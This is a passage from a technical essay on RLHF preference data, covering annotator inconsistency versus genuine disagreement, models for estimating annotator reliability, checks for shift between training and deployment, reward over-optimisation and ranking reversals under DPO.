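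Memory causes the opposite problem to carelessness, because it makes random errors look like differences in taste. The repeat identity requires the two responses to be independent once the person's type is fixed. If half of the annotators in world A remember their first label and repeat it, self-contradiction drops from 42% to 21%. The estimated $\tau$ is then 0.42, although everyone has the same preference.

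A long delay reduces this risk but gives people time to change. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored 250 of the texts. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either person's did with their own first scores. The repeat identity rules out this pattern, because people who differ only by a fixed type can't agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. These annotators gave scores on a scale rather than choosing between answers, but in preference data the same pattern would produce a negative $\tau$, which is impossible for a variance. A developer who finds a $\tau$ more negative than chance would explain should suspect that the annotators or their understanding of the task changed between rounds.

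Saravanan and colleagues ran all their experiments on artificial populations built from the constructions in their proofs, without human labels or a trained reward model. The experiments confirm that the formulas work when the assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence about how often real annotators contradict themselves.

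## How much recorded disagreement is error

Few public preference datasets let anyone calculate what share of their disagreement is error. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a comparison of annotator pools, explains that the PRISM dataset assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. The HelpSteer2 dataset was released with combined scores and no annotator identities. Researchers have therefore relied on indirect evidence and drawn opposite conclusions from it.

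### Agreement with others and with oneself

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes agreement rates from earlier projects of 76% for comparisons of summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. If all pairs of answers are equally contested, 73% agreement between two people means that labels split 84/16 between the two answers in each pair. The 16% could come from flipped labels, as in world A, or from a minority with different tastes, as in world B.

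Retests are rarer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a language model to use what it remembers about a user, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had initially called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

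These people agreed with themselves less often than different people agreed with each other on general instructions. If both figures came from one dataset, it would show no sign of persistent disagreement. But the tasks were different, and the margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 points either way. The scale also allowed a tie, so a person who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent.

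A reward model's accuracy is a poor test for errors in its training labels. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and four kinds of reward model still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The flips mostly lowered the models' confidence, pulling their predicted probabilities towards 50%. This happened sooner on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset than on some others, which Shen and colleagues take as a hint that its labels were noisier to begin with, though differing preferences would have the same effect.

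### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences* provides the best-known evidence that most disagreement is legitimate. It uses the individual annotations behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the paper treats the difference between an annotator's scores for the two answers as that annotator's preference.

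A pair of answers counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. Agreement beyond chance, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by apparent cause.

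| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: one refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
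| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. A task is underspecified when the two answers follow different but sensible readings of it. For example, given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a server and the other began to imitate a command line. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of them.

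However, the last row of the table covers hallucinations and other faults in the models' answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The table has no row for annotators who misclicked or stopped reading, and the coders could hardly have recognised these errors from the text. If an annotator clicks carelessly on a pair in which one answer is seven times as long as the other, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste about length. The study shows only that most disagreements could have a sensible cause. Knowing how often answers also differ in length when all the annotators agree would help show whether length really divides people.

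The share of diverging pairs also doesn't show how much disagreement is error. Suppose four annotators always have the same firm preference and each label has a 12% chance of being flipped. The chance that no label is flipped is $0.88^4$, or 60%, so about 40% of pairs would diverge, almost exactly the share in MultiPref.

A standard reward model can't identify the diverging pairs either. When Zhang and colleagues used a small gap between two predicted rewards as a sign of divided opinion, they did slightly worse than guessing on both datasets. An AI judge named a winner about as often in diverging MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as in pairs on which people agreed (73.1%).

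### Answers made up on the spot

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should ask whether annotators have preferences at all before asking how to combine them. The paper draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later work showed that people may choose one option over another yet score the second higher.

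Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference but wants to complete the task. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms from whatever seems important at that moment. A *measurement artifact* comes from confusion or a faulty form, and a *genuine preference* reflects the person's values or tastes, even if these aren't fully settled. Non-attitudes correspond to the share $\alpha$ in the previous section. Constructed preferences are harder to classify, because the person does care about something but might weigh it differently at another time.

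Ghafouri and colleagues first studied PRISM, a dataset in which people scored answers out of 100. They compared scores that the same person gave to answers to similar prompts, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies in 683 pairs of ratings, or 20%. But they matched the pairs by prompt, so the two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases, and giving different scores to different answers isn't inconsistent. In a robustness check in their appendix, they used the same similarity threshold but counted 43,933 pairs and found a rate of 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are eligible.

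When the prompt, answer and model all had to match, 44 cases remained, which Ghafouri and colleagues classified by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

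All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the criteria was the coders' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't show how common non-attitudes are, because it contained only inconsistent ratings.

### The inconsistency ratio

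The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Few of its prompts are close paraphrases, so Ghafouri and colleagues devised a measure that doesn't need repeated questions. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and a theme label counted only if all three models agreed on it. For every annotator $a$ who had rated at least five prompts on theme $t$, the ratio is

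$$R_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings, drawn at random}}$$

The ratio is well below 1 when a person rates prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts in general, and near 1 when the theme makes no difference to the spread of their ratings. Most annotators had average ratios below 1, and the values formed a continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation.

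Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that removing high-inconsistency annotators reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

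The counts in the appendix make the 18.6% figure hard to interpret. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when only low-inconsistency annotators took part, and for 11 when only high-inconsistency annotators did. The figure could represent the 17 changes among about 91 prompts, or all 28 changes among about 150. If there were about 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent annotators would have changed only about 11% of the labels.

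A larger problem is that the ratio also penalises annotators for noticing differences between prompts. The average annotator gave a harm score of 6 to a question about which degrees Goldman Sachs executives hold, and 51 to one about the personal details that a named school records for its pupils. If both prompts belong to the privacy theme, an annotator who sees this difference has a higher variance within the theme than one who objects to every question about personal information. The second annotator would look more consistent and also rate prompts as more harmful, which is the pattern Ghafouri and colleagues found. The changed labels show that filtering matters, but not that it makes the labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

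Their statistical model also suggests that filtering out individual annotators is the wrong approach. Differences between annotators account for only about a ninth of the variance in the ratio (0.008), while differences between themes account for about half (0.036). The other 0.026 is residual variance.

Ratings of reworded prompts give more direct evidence of unstable judgements. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues consider equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24.2% for two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 5.0% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs. One annotator rated one reactor request at 100 and the other at 0. Three pairs is a small sample, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but a 100-point difference is hard to explain as a stable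 preference.

### When several answers are acceptable

Forced choices can create a third kind of apparent disagreement, in which people don't object to either answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

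Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers separately, rather than choose one, and give a short reason. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, many of them about religion, language or politics. At least two answers won majority support on 85 prompts (79%). Keeping only the most popular answer would discard the others with majority support, and 44 prompts had no single most popular answer.

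The 79% is weak evidence of a shared view that several answers are valid, because random ticking would produce about the same number. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted each answer independently with that probability, an answer would have had a 72% chance of winning at least two of three votes, and at least two of the three answers would have won majority support on about 80% of prompts.

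To check for indiscriminate acceptance, Chua and colleagues tested whether participants who accepted more answers agreed less with the majority. They found no such relationship, but random ticking wouldn't create one either, so the result doesn't rule it out. The written reasons are better evidence that participants chose deliberately. For example, some accepted an answer on using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

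When the form allowed it, people in the study accepted more than one answer in 70% of 321 judgements. If people find both answers in a pair acceptable but must choose one, they may disagree without a mistake or a conflict of values. However, a person can find two answers acceptable and still firmly prefer one.

### Estimating reliability with a separate truth for each group

Statistical models can help look for errors without asking any annotator the same question twice. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method jointly estimates how reliable each annotator is and which labels are correct, whereas a majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. MACE, a later method, assumes that on each item an annotator either gives the correct label or "spams", meaning labels without regard to the truth. Both methods assume that every item has one correct label, so they treat a minority that consistently disagrees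 as unreliable.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, relax that assumption by giving each group of annotators its own correct label. Their model describes how labels arise in four steps:

1. Every item has a true label for each group. Before seeing any data, the model treats all possible labels as equally likely.
2. On each item, annotator $j$ pays attention with probability $c_j$, which is their competence.
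3. If they pay attention, they give their own group's true label.
4. If they don't, they choose according to a personal habit, such as always clicking the first option.

Fitting the model reverses this process. The algorithm starts with provisional estimates of everyone's competence and habits and uses them to calculate the probable true label for each group. It then uses those labels to update the estimates, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

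Suppose five people compare a short answer with a long one, and inattentive annotators choose at random. Three members of the majority group pick the short answer. In the minority group, a careful annotator with a competence of 0.9 picks the long answer, and a careless one with a competence of 0.2 picks the short one. The short answer wins a majority vote by four to one, and a model that assumes a single correct answer would very probably give the same result.

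For the minority group, NUTMEG uses only the last two labels. The careful annotator gives the group's true label 95% of the time, so that label favours "long" by 19 to 1. The careless annotator is right 60% of the time, so that label favours "short" by 1.5 to 1. Together the two labels favour "long" by about 13 to 1, which is a 93% probability that the minority prefers the long answer. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the careful annotator's label, so it is only as reliable as the estimate of that annotator's competence.

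Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As they increased the share of items on which the groups disagreed, the other methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's true labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained accurate for the majority. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But when the groups almost never disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did.

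Small groups need many more labels. With 10% spam and disagreement between the groups on 20% of items, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority making up 30% of annotators. For a 10% minority, even 15 labels per item didn't reach that accuracy. One reason is that five randomly chosen annotators include nobody from a 10% minority on 59% of items. NUTMEG can fill such gaps using other items with similar labels, but Ivey and colleagues turned this off in their test on real data to avoid adding noise.

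That test used POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings with demographic information about the annotators. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on different versions of the labels and measured how well they predicted the spread of labels from new annotators in each demographic group. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels beat training on majority votes, MACE's labels or all the raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

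These are ratings of single texts, not choices between a model's answers, so the gain for politeness may not carry over to preference data.

### How the choice of groups decides the result

The offensiveness result suggests that people's disagreements didn't match their demographic groups. Ivey and colleagues read the examples and described differences such as whether vulgar language makes an encouraging remark offensive. People of the same age, race or education can disagree about that.

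Grouping annotators by a trait unrelated to their preference can make the model count preferences as errors. In World B, 30% of people prefer long answers and no label is wrong. If a developer groups the annotators by gender and the preference is equally common among men and women, both groups split 70/30. The model then infers that the true label is "short" for both and treats the other 30% as spam. If the developer groups people by preferred length instead, the model infers a different true label for each group and finds no errors.

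How much disagreement NUTMEG counts as noise depends on how the developer groups the annotators. If everyone is in one group, NUTMEG assumes a single truth, as MACE does, and treats lasting disagreement as unreliability. If each person has a separate group, nobody can contradict their group, so the model has no basis for finding errors.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators by how often they agree with each other instead of by demographics. This could identify annotators who like long answers without any other information about them. But it could also group annotators who just click on the first answer, or who misread the instructions in the same way, and treat their shared mistake as a valid view.

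*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) suggests dividing the variation in labels, before choosing any groups, into parts due to the item, the annotator and the relationship between them. It is defensible to assume a single truth if most of the variation comes from the items and features such as ambiguity predict the errors well. Otherwise, the paper recommends preserving the disagreement and collecting more information, including repeated labels.

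### Taste or improvisation

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and their warnings mainly concern ambiguous questions and questions about values. Zhang and colleagues studied comparisons, while Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores out of 100, which can vary without changing which answer someone prefers. Someone who scores an answer 87 one week and 54 the next may still prefer it to the same alternative both times.

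Both studies also inferred annotators' reasons from the text, without going back to ask them. Zhang and colleagues inferred a taste for length when two answers differed in length, and Ghafouri and colleagues inferred that nobody could have a preference about a greeting.

Asking people for reasons isn't a complete solution, because written reasons like those in *Hidden Consensus* may be explanations that people invent afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped four of the choices that each of 50 annotators had made between AI-written answers. Thirty-nine annotators noticed none of their swaps, and some people justified the answer they had rejected. But some who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that a preference had survived, so missing a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary.

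Developers can't safely assume that a minority label is wrong, because many disagreements involve differences that people could reasonably care about, or that it expresses a lasting value, because people often change their judgement when asked about the same thing again. Turning these findings into a general percentage of error would require data in which several people each judge the same pairs more than once.

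### Who disappears when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or giving less weight to annotators who fail consistency checks, but warn that this can discard useful information. One annotator may choose the short answer 75% of the time because they like brevity but sometimes want more detail. Another may firmly prefer short answers but click at random half the time, which also gives 75%. Both will repeat their earlier choice $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time, so a consistency check can't distinguish the weak preference from the random clicking.

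Removing the first person makes the remaining population look more certain than it is. A reward model trained on the remaining labels will learn larger gaps between answers, and a method for finding groups may find sharper divisions. Filtering can also favour one side. In PluriHarms, annotators with high inconsistency ratios were more permissive, so excluding them made the collective standard stricter.

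Short consistency tests add their own errors. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, but with 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 62.5% has a standard error of about 11 points. A 60% cutoff would therefore keep or remove many annotators with scores near that level by chance.

Filtering comparisons instead of people has a similar drawback. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgements for testing models, because the "slightly better" ones were so inconsistent. The remaining labels are more repeatable, but they can't show whether a model handles close comparisons well.

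Items with known answers can distinguish the two people who like short answers, just as they distinguish worlds A and F. Someone who clicks at random half the time should get about a quarter of these items wrong.

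## Checking whether training data match deployment

Because Worlds B and C have identical training data, a developer can tell them apart only by comparing that data with data from deployment, one link of the chain at a time.

| What may have shifted | Test | Data needed | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Train a classifier to tell training prompts from deployment prompts | Prompts from both, no labels | The prompts differ, though perhaps in ways that don't matter |
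| Answers | Check the reward model's accuracy and confidence against fresh labels | New labels on the current model's answers | The reward model's predictions don't carry over |
| People | Compare annotators with users from the same group | Labels from both on the same pairs, with group membership | A difference that vanishes within groups comes from the mix of groups |
| Preferences over time | Ask the same people the same questions at different dates | Identifiers, dates and repeats | Extra switching, or switching mostly in one direction, suggests that preferences moved |

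### Prompts

For the classifier test, a developer takes equal numbers of training and deployment prompts, trains a classifier on half of each to tell the two sets apart, and tests it on the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy of $a$ means the distributions differ by at least $2a-1$ in total variation distance, which is the share of one distribution that would have to move to turn it into the other. At 65% accuracy, that share is at least 30%. With 1,000 test prompts from each side, the standard error of the accuracy is about one percentage point.

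The classifier can be highly accurate for a trivial reason, such as a vendor stripping out line breaks. It helps to read the prompts it sorts most confidently and to collect labels on some of them.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured prompt shift in WildChat, a collection of real conversations from 2023 and 2024, using MAUVE, a similarity score between 0 and 1. Random samples of prompts scored 0.96 against each other. The average score was 0.61 between groups of users who differed in when they joined or how much they wrote, 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo.

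They then fine-tuned language models on one slice of the data and used GPT-4o to compare each with a model trained on the slice that the test prompts came from. Models trained on earlier months lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different group of users lost 87% and won 2%, even though user groups showed the smallest shift in prompts, so the measured size of a shift was a poor predictor of the drop in performance.

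This is partly because the two models in the time comparison were trained on data from many of the same months. The training answers also came from several OpenAI models, so if user groups differed in which ones they used, the answers differed between groups along with the prompts. The figures are for models that write answers, so they don't apply directly to reward models.

### Answers

Reward models seem to handle unfamiliar prompts better than unfamiliar answers. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on English texts (the prompts) and summaries (the answers), then translated one or both into French, Spanish and German. Translation should not change which summary is better, so the original labels remained usable.

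Accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated answers and 64.4% with both. The calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 14.5% to 10.8% when only the prompts were translated and rose to about 20% when the answers were.

LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted and deleted words at random in the prompts and summaries. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the team expected, which suggests that the model scored summaries largely without using the text in the prompt. Slightly scrambling the summaries lowered accuracy faster than confidence, and heavier scrambling lowered both, so the model was most overconfident on slightly scrambled summaries.

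*Generalization Analogies* (2023) suggests that such patterns arise partly because reward models typically give higher scores to text that a language model assigns a high probability. Across 69 distribution shifts, LLaMA reward models performed very well on extreme changes of subject or difficulty but often failed on narrow ones, such as when a prompt offered $100 for a wrong answer.

LeVine and colleagues built a simple automatic detector for unfamiliar answers from the two rewards that the model gives to a pair. Given one familiar pair and one with translated answers, it identified the translated one 73% of the time. With translated prompts, it did so 63% of the time. A likely weakness is that it depends on the overall level of the rewards, while Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between them.

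### Why falling accuracy doesn't identify the cause

Even a perfect reward model can lose accuracy after deployment. If the true reward gap between two answers is 1.1, people pick the better one 75% of the time, and no model can predict their choices more accurately than that. If a newer language model writes answers that are closer in quality, with a gap of 0.5, the limit falls to 62%. A perfect model's confidence would also fall to 62%, so a calibration check would show that the model is still correct. A model that still predicts 75% is overconfident, and the cause might be unfamiliar answers, careless new annotators or users with different preferences.

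Test formats change accuracy too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models scored about 20 points lower on its benchmark than on the predecessor. The new benchmark uses mostly unseen prompts from real users, but models must also pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, provide enough data to see how misleading a raw drop can be. Among other experiments, they trained Llama reward models on the original labels of three helpfulness datasets and tested each on all three:

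| Trained on | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Because some datasets are harder to predict than others, it is fairer to compare models down each column, against the model trained on the test dataset, than to compare one model's accuracy across datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer3 lost 18 points when tested on Anthropic Helpful, but about 7 of those points reflect the dataset's difficulty, since even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there. The model trained on Anthropic Helpful lost barely a point on UltraFeedback, but it was still 6 points below the model trained on UltraFeedback.

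The remaining 12-point gap between the first two models on Anthropic Helpful has no identified cause. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the datasets also differ in their prompts and labelling rules. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged the answers. Le and colleagues say their data can't separate the effects of these differences.

### Fresh labels from the original annotators

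Bringing back the original annotators keeps the people fixed while everything else varies. Suppose a reward model is 75% accurate on held-out training data but 62% accurate on users' labels for new pairs. A developer could narrow down the cause of the drop in three steps.

1. The original annotators relabel some of the old pairs. If they contradict their old labels no more often than they did after a short delay, their preferences and their care have probably stayed the same.
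2. They label the new pairs. If the reward model's accuracy on these labels is back near 75%, it handles the new pairs well and the users want something different. If it stays near 62%, the trouble lies in the prompts or the answers.
3. In the second case, they label old prompts with new answers, and new prompts with answers from the old model. Whichever combination brings the accuracy down contains the shift.

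Each new pair should get several labels, because disagreement among them shows how contested the pair is. Single labels can obscure a reward model's improvement. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a series of social chat models built from Llama 3.1, training improved a reward model's accuracy against one randomly chosen label per pair by about one point at best, from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%, though such pairs also tend to be easier.

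If the original annotators have left, new ones from the same vendor are the next best choice, but then differences in the labels could again be due to the change in people.

### Shift that training creates

Training itself causes some of the shift in answers, because reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a form of distribution shift, in which the reward model has to extrapolate if training leads to styles or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons. Selecting the highest-scoring of many answers makes this worse, because that answer is likely to be overrated, even if the reward model's errors are harmless on average.

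The result is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human annotators. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its reference, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero at $e^{a/b}$, so going about 2.7 times as far as the peak cancels all of it. Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov and other colleagues found that the same curve fitted DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*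 (2024), with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward.

More comparisons postpone the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain of roughly

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where $s$ is the spread of true rewards among answers, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $M$ the number of comparisons. The idea is that the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies about $s\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, raise the limit by only about 40%.

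The square-root-logarithm curve fitted well when the researchers trained reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It also held when they added choice randomness that made 33.6% of labels contradict the gold ranking. They recommend letting the model's distance from its reference grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. They have not yet tested the curve on human labels.

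*CharacterFlywheel* describes over-optimisation in a live product. Its developers used two reward models, one trained on internal conversations and the other on user traffic. The user-traffic model scored version 12 of the chatbot above the previous version in 70.7% of cases, well above the usual 50–65%, while the internal model did so in only 43.7%. In a live test, the measure of how intensively people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning. This check needs no new labels, but it would miss a weakness that both reward models share, because their scores would agree.

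The direct test is to sample answers at several points during training, collect fresh labels and compare them with the reward model's predictions. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for tasks with an answer key, using 25,600 answers per training run. The new reward's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same model, and its average reward never rose above the true share of correct answers. So a reward can stay fairly well calibrated as training changes the answers, at least when there is an answer key and people's preferences don't affect the labels.

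Accuracy on a fixed benchmark can't replace this test. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with how well a language model performs after RLHF, because the metric treats every misranked pair as equally harmful. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually improved the correlation, but the correlation could still be weak. Malik and colleagues found that even a high-scoring reward model can lead to much worse results if it comes from a different model lineage than the language model being trained.

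The choice of training answers also matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) found that adding more low-scoring answers to the training comparisons made the reward model more accurate on the test set, while adding more high-scoring ones made it much less accurate. The original training answers clustered around a score of 25, but the rejected answers in the test set averaged about 15, and the extra low-scoring answers helped cover that range.

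### People and dates

World C is easier to recognise if a developer knows something about who prefers what. Suppose 90% of beginners and 10% of experts prefer long answers. If a quarter of the annotators are beginners, 30% of the labels will favour the long answer. If three quarters of the users are beginners, 70% of users will prefer it. When annotators and users judge the same pairs, their overall figures will be 40 points apart, but the figures within each group will match. The shift is then in the proportions of beginners and experts, and reweighting the groups corrects it.

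If annotators and users from the same group still disagree, reweighting by that group won't be enough. The groups may be too coarse, or the setting may matter. For example, a beginner paid to judge an answer may value thoroughness more than a beginner who needs help in a hurry. Researchers could separate these two explanations by having some people judge pairs both as annotators and as users.

Detecting changes over time also requires asking the same people again, and a baseline for comparison. If their preferences are stable, people should contradict their earlier answers about as often after six months as on the same day, apart from the effect of memory. About as many should also switch from the short answer to the long one as the other way, however noisy their labels are. If 65 out of 100 switches go towards the long answer, that is three standard errors from an even split, and something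 systematic has changed (this is McNemar's test). An even split doesn't prove that preferences are stable, since some people may have changed their minds in each direction, so the comparison with short delays is still necessary.

The kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues had this design, with repeats both within and between sessions. They also fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). In three of four tests, prediction errors for the least stable participants grew with the number of questions since training. Two weeks is a short time for values to change, and the study can't show what happens over the life of a product.

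*CharacterFlywheel* covers several months but does not follow individuals. A reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 scored 72.5% on that month's batch of fixed conversations, but 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the October, November and December batches. This drop is more likely to reflect different kinds of prompts and answers in each batch than a rapid change in taste. The whole drop had happened by October, whereas steady drift would have continued. Each time the developers added a new batch to the training data, accuracy on it rose above 72%, and accuracy on the older batches held up. One model could hardly have fitted the old and new batches if people had reversed their preferences on similar pairs.

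### When resampling answers reverses a ranking

When people differ in their preferences, a shift in answers between training and deployment can change which answer the model learns to favour, even if the data are unlimited and every label is correct.

The reason is that DPO ranks answers by their Borda count. Let $D(y')$ be the share of answer $y'$ among the answers drawn for comparison, and $P(y \succ y')$ the share of the population that picks $y$ over $y'$. The Borda count of $y$ is then

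$$B(y) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

DPO's implied reward is $\hat r(y) = \beta\log\rho(y)$. If both answers in a pair come from $D$ and the model is flexible enough, the slope of the loss is zero when, for every answer $y$,

$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big) = B(y)$$

The left side depends on $y$ only through $\hat r(y)$ and increases with $\hat r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher implied reward. The same holds for an ordinary reward model.

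Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers and two equally common types of user, here called U and V:

| | Reward for type U | Reward for type V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, type U picks answer 1 over answer 2 in 99.3% of cases and type V in 0.2%, which averages to 49.8%. Answer 1 beats answer 3 in 57.5% of cases, and answer 2 beats answer 3 in 52.0%. So answer 2 narrowly wins the direct contest, but answer 1 does better against answer 3. If answer 3 has a share $q$ of the draws and the other two split the rest equally, answer 2's lead is

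$$B(2)-B(1) = 0.00211\,(1-q) - 0.0545\,q$$

At $q = 2\%$ the lead is 0.00098, so the model learns to rank answer 2 higher. At $q = 4\%$ the lead is −0.00015, so the model learns to rank answer 1 higher. The order reverses at about $q = 3.7\%$, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the average reward favours answer 2 throughout.

In this example, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the answers equally often, DPO would produce answer 2 about 4% more often than answer 1 in the first case, and answer 1 about 0.6% more often than answer 2 in the second. Random error would hide such small differences in any real dataset. But if all three answers had equal shares, DPO would produce answer 1 nearly twice as often as answer 2, whereas the best policy for the average reward would produce answer 2 about 148 times as often as answer 1.

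To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option for 136. In half of those 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the draws away from an even split was enough to change the ranking. The comparisons were simulated from survey answers, so the 20% isn't an estimate for preference datasets.

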